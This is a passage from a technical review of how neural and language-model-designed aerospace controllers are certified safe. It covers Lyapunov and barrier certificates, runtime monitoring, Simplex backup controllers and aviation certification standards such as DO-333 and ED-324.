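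In the companion paper, *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024), Mandal, Newell and Ravaioli report that several approaches based on computing reachable states failed to provide the guarantees they wanted, so certificates were still needed.

Larger controllers have since become test problems. *Closing the Loop* (2026) includes a docking network with two layers of 256 units and a horizon of 40 seconds. A proof over a fixed horizon does not cover behavior after that horizon. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) studies a different design, in which a neural network adds a bounded correction to a standard linear controller.

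*Proof-Carrying Evolution* (Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to propose the numbers in an explicit control law and its certificate, with no neural controller. For docking, the controller is linear and V is quadratic. The checks follow much the same order as the five stages: a numerical screen, an exact check that takes milliseconds, a Lean proof for the best designs, and an audit for unfinished steps or unapproved axioms.

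Their docking certificate includes a deadline. Suppose V is at most c at the start, shrinks by a factor ρ or more at each step, and is never less than α‖z‖², where z is the state. After n steps,

α‖z‖² ≤ ρⁿc,

so the spacecraft is within a tolerance r once ρⁿc ≤ αr². With c/α = 2, ρ = 0.85 and r = 0.02, this takes 53 steps. The strongest language models found designs with a typical proved bound of about 38 one-second steps. The starts are only 1.1 to 1.3 metres from the target, and the basic model places no limit on thrust, so the result is not directly comparable with that of Mandal and colleagues.

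Jain and colleagues also tested whether controllers can be certified after the search instead of during it. Searches that kept certified candidates produced new certified designs in every run, whereas searches without this rule produced none. They later found certificates for only 2 of the 9,399 controllers from the unverified search. Each check took a few milliseconds, so verifying throughout the search took far less computing time.

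### Checking the certificate during operation

During a single approach, a spacecraft visits a tiny part of the region that a full proof has to cover. At 100 grid points per axis, a region with six state variables needs 10¹² points, but a single path through it needs only about 100. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) uses this difference to check a barrier function while the system runs.

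At each observation, the monitor computes a region that contains every state the system could reach within a chosen time. This requires a model of the system and the limits on the commands, but not the controller. If the region touches the unsafe set, the monitor finds the nearby boundary of the barrier function and checks the function's linear pieces there. A failed check triggers a warning or a fail-safe.

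The monitor must check far enough ahead to allow for its own computing time. Suppose it measures the state every 0.1 seconds and the fail-safe needs h seconds to act. The check may take up to 0.1 seconds, and the next result arrives up to 0.1 seconds after that, so each check must cover the next 0.2 + h seconds.

Henzinger and colleagues tested a runtime monitor on a satellite rendezvous with six state variables. A full check of a barrier function with eight layers of 16 units had not finished after two hours. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even when it checked 20 seconds ahead, and the controller acted every 100 milliseconds. However, their guarantee requires every check to finish on time, so an engineer also needs an upper bound on how long a check can take.

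The results depend strongly on how far ahead the monitor checks. For a larger barrier function that the full check had already refuted, the monitor found violations in 5 of 323 runs with a 4-second horizon and in 181 with a 20-second horizon. In the other runs it found no fault near the paths taken, which does not show that the barrier function was valid.

Henzinger and colleagues note that the monitor may slow down near the boundary, where it has more pieces to check, and that a warning there may come too late. A longer horizon gives more time to react but enlarges the predicted region, which can cause more false alarms.

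### A simpler controller in reserve

A warning helps only if the system can do something safe in response. In the Simplex architecture, a verified backup controller takes over when the main one is about to cause harm. Shielding is similar but changes individual unsafe commands.

The backup controller has to take over while the state is still inside the region where that controller is proved stable. Suppose that region is the set where a certificate V_b is at most 1, and V_b can rise by at most 0.5 per second under any command the main controller can give. If the system checks V_b every 0.1 seconds and needs another 0.1 seconds to switch, V_b can rise by up to 0.1 before the backup acts. The system must therefore start switching as soon as it measures V_b above 0.9.

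In this arrangement, the backup can be a linear controller with a quadratic certificate, which a solver may verify in seconds. The main controller can be a large neural network without any certificate, provided the proof covers every command it could give before switching to the backup. Engineers can then use random runs to measure how often the backup takes over. The two-channel argument about software reliability also relies on testing for the complex part and proof for the simple one.

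However, the backup's region may be small, which greatly restricts the main controller. Some systems also have no simple safe action. A ground robot can usually brake, but an aircraft partway through the transition to forward flight cannot stop where it is. The switch, the sensors and the estimate of V_b each need separate evidence that they work correctly, since a fault in any of them could disable both controllers.

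### What the rules accept

Civil aviation already accepts formal proofs about conventional software. DO-333, the 2011 formal methods supplement to the airborne software standard DO-178C, allows sound formal analysis to replace some reviews and tests. Engineers must still test the program on the computer that will run it. A tool that replaces a verification step generally needs its own qualification unless someone checks its output. This is a practical reason for the fifth stage, because a small proof checker is easier to examine than a large branch-and-bound program.

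Neural networks fit poorly into these standards because engineers are expected to trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, and no requirement corresponds to a particular weight. The engineering standards body SAE International produced a gap analysis, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, to explain why existing standards "cannot be reliably used" for AI. EUROCAE, its European partner in aviation electronics, refers to the "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" of AI systems. Most of the controllers discussed here are deterministic, however, because a network with fixed weights always gives the same command for the same input. A certificate can also make tracing easier, since it connects a requirement such as "stay out of this region" to the whole network.

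SAE International and EUROCAE have been writing a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. In slides from August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026, while EUROCAE's list of planned documents gave 31 December 2026.

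In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers to quantify how well a trained model generalises beyond its training data. Bounds from random samples could help them do this if the samples represent real operation. Ryan (2026) reported in September, in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, that the agency is moving toward separate requirements for different areas of aviation.

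In industrial control, IEC 61508 highly recommends formal proof as well as probabilistic testing at its most demanding level. A developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique has to justify the decision.

### When no proof is affordable

The case for relying on tests is strongest for systems like the one with ten state variables, for which Kong and colleagues could offer only a sampled guarantee. Requiring a proof would exclude such controllers, or push engineers toward networks that are easy to verify but may perform worse. Mandal and colleagues verified a network with 20 units per layer, although a larger one had passed its simulated trials. Tests can also include the real sensors, delays and software, which a proof about equations leaves out. Jain and colleagues' ranking of controllers for pursuing a moving target changed when they used a more accurate approximation of the dynamics.

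Testing may be enough where failures do little harm. If a warehouse robot can stop safely after an error, a bound of one failure in 10,000 runs might be acceptable, and tests can establish it. The robot will also keep producing data, so the operator can notice if conditions drift from those in the tests.

The reply is that test results are no stronger just because proof is expensive. Butler and Finelli argued that no feasible number of test runs can establish the failure rates that aviation requires. Tests also provide much less assurance if someone deliberately steers the system towards a weakness. For the pursuit task, Jain and colleagues proved a bound that holds for every strategy the target could follow within its thrust limit, while simulation could have tested only some of those strategies.

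When proving the whole controller stable is impractical, an engineer can still try to prove a weaker claim. The claim might cover a smaller sublevel set, guarantee a lower probability of success, or apply only to the backup controller and the rule for switching to it. If even that is impractical and a failure could kill someone, the remaining choices are to restrict where the system operates, keep a person able to take over in time, or not deploy it.
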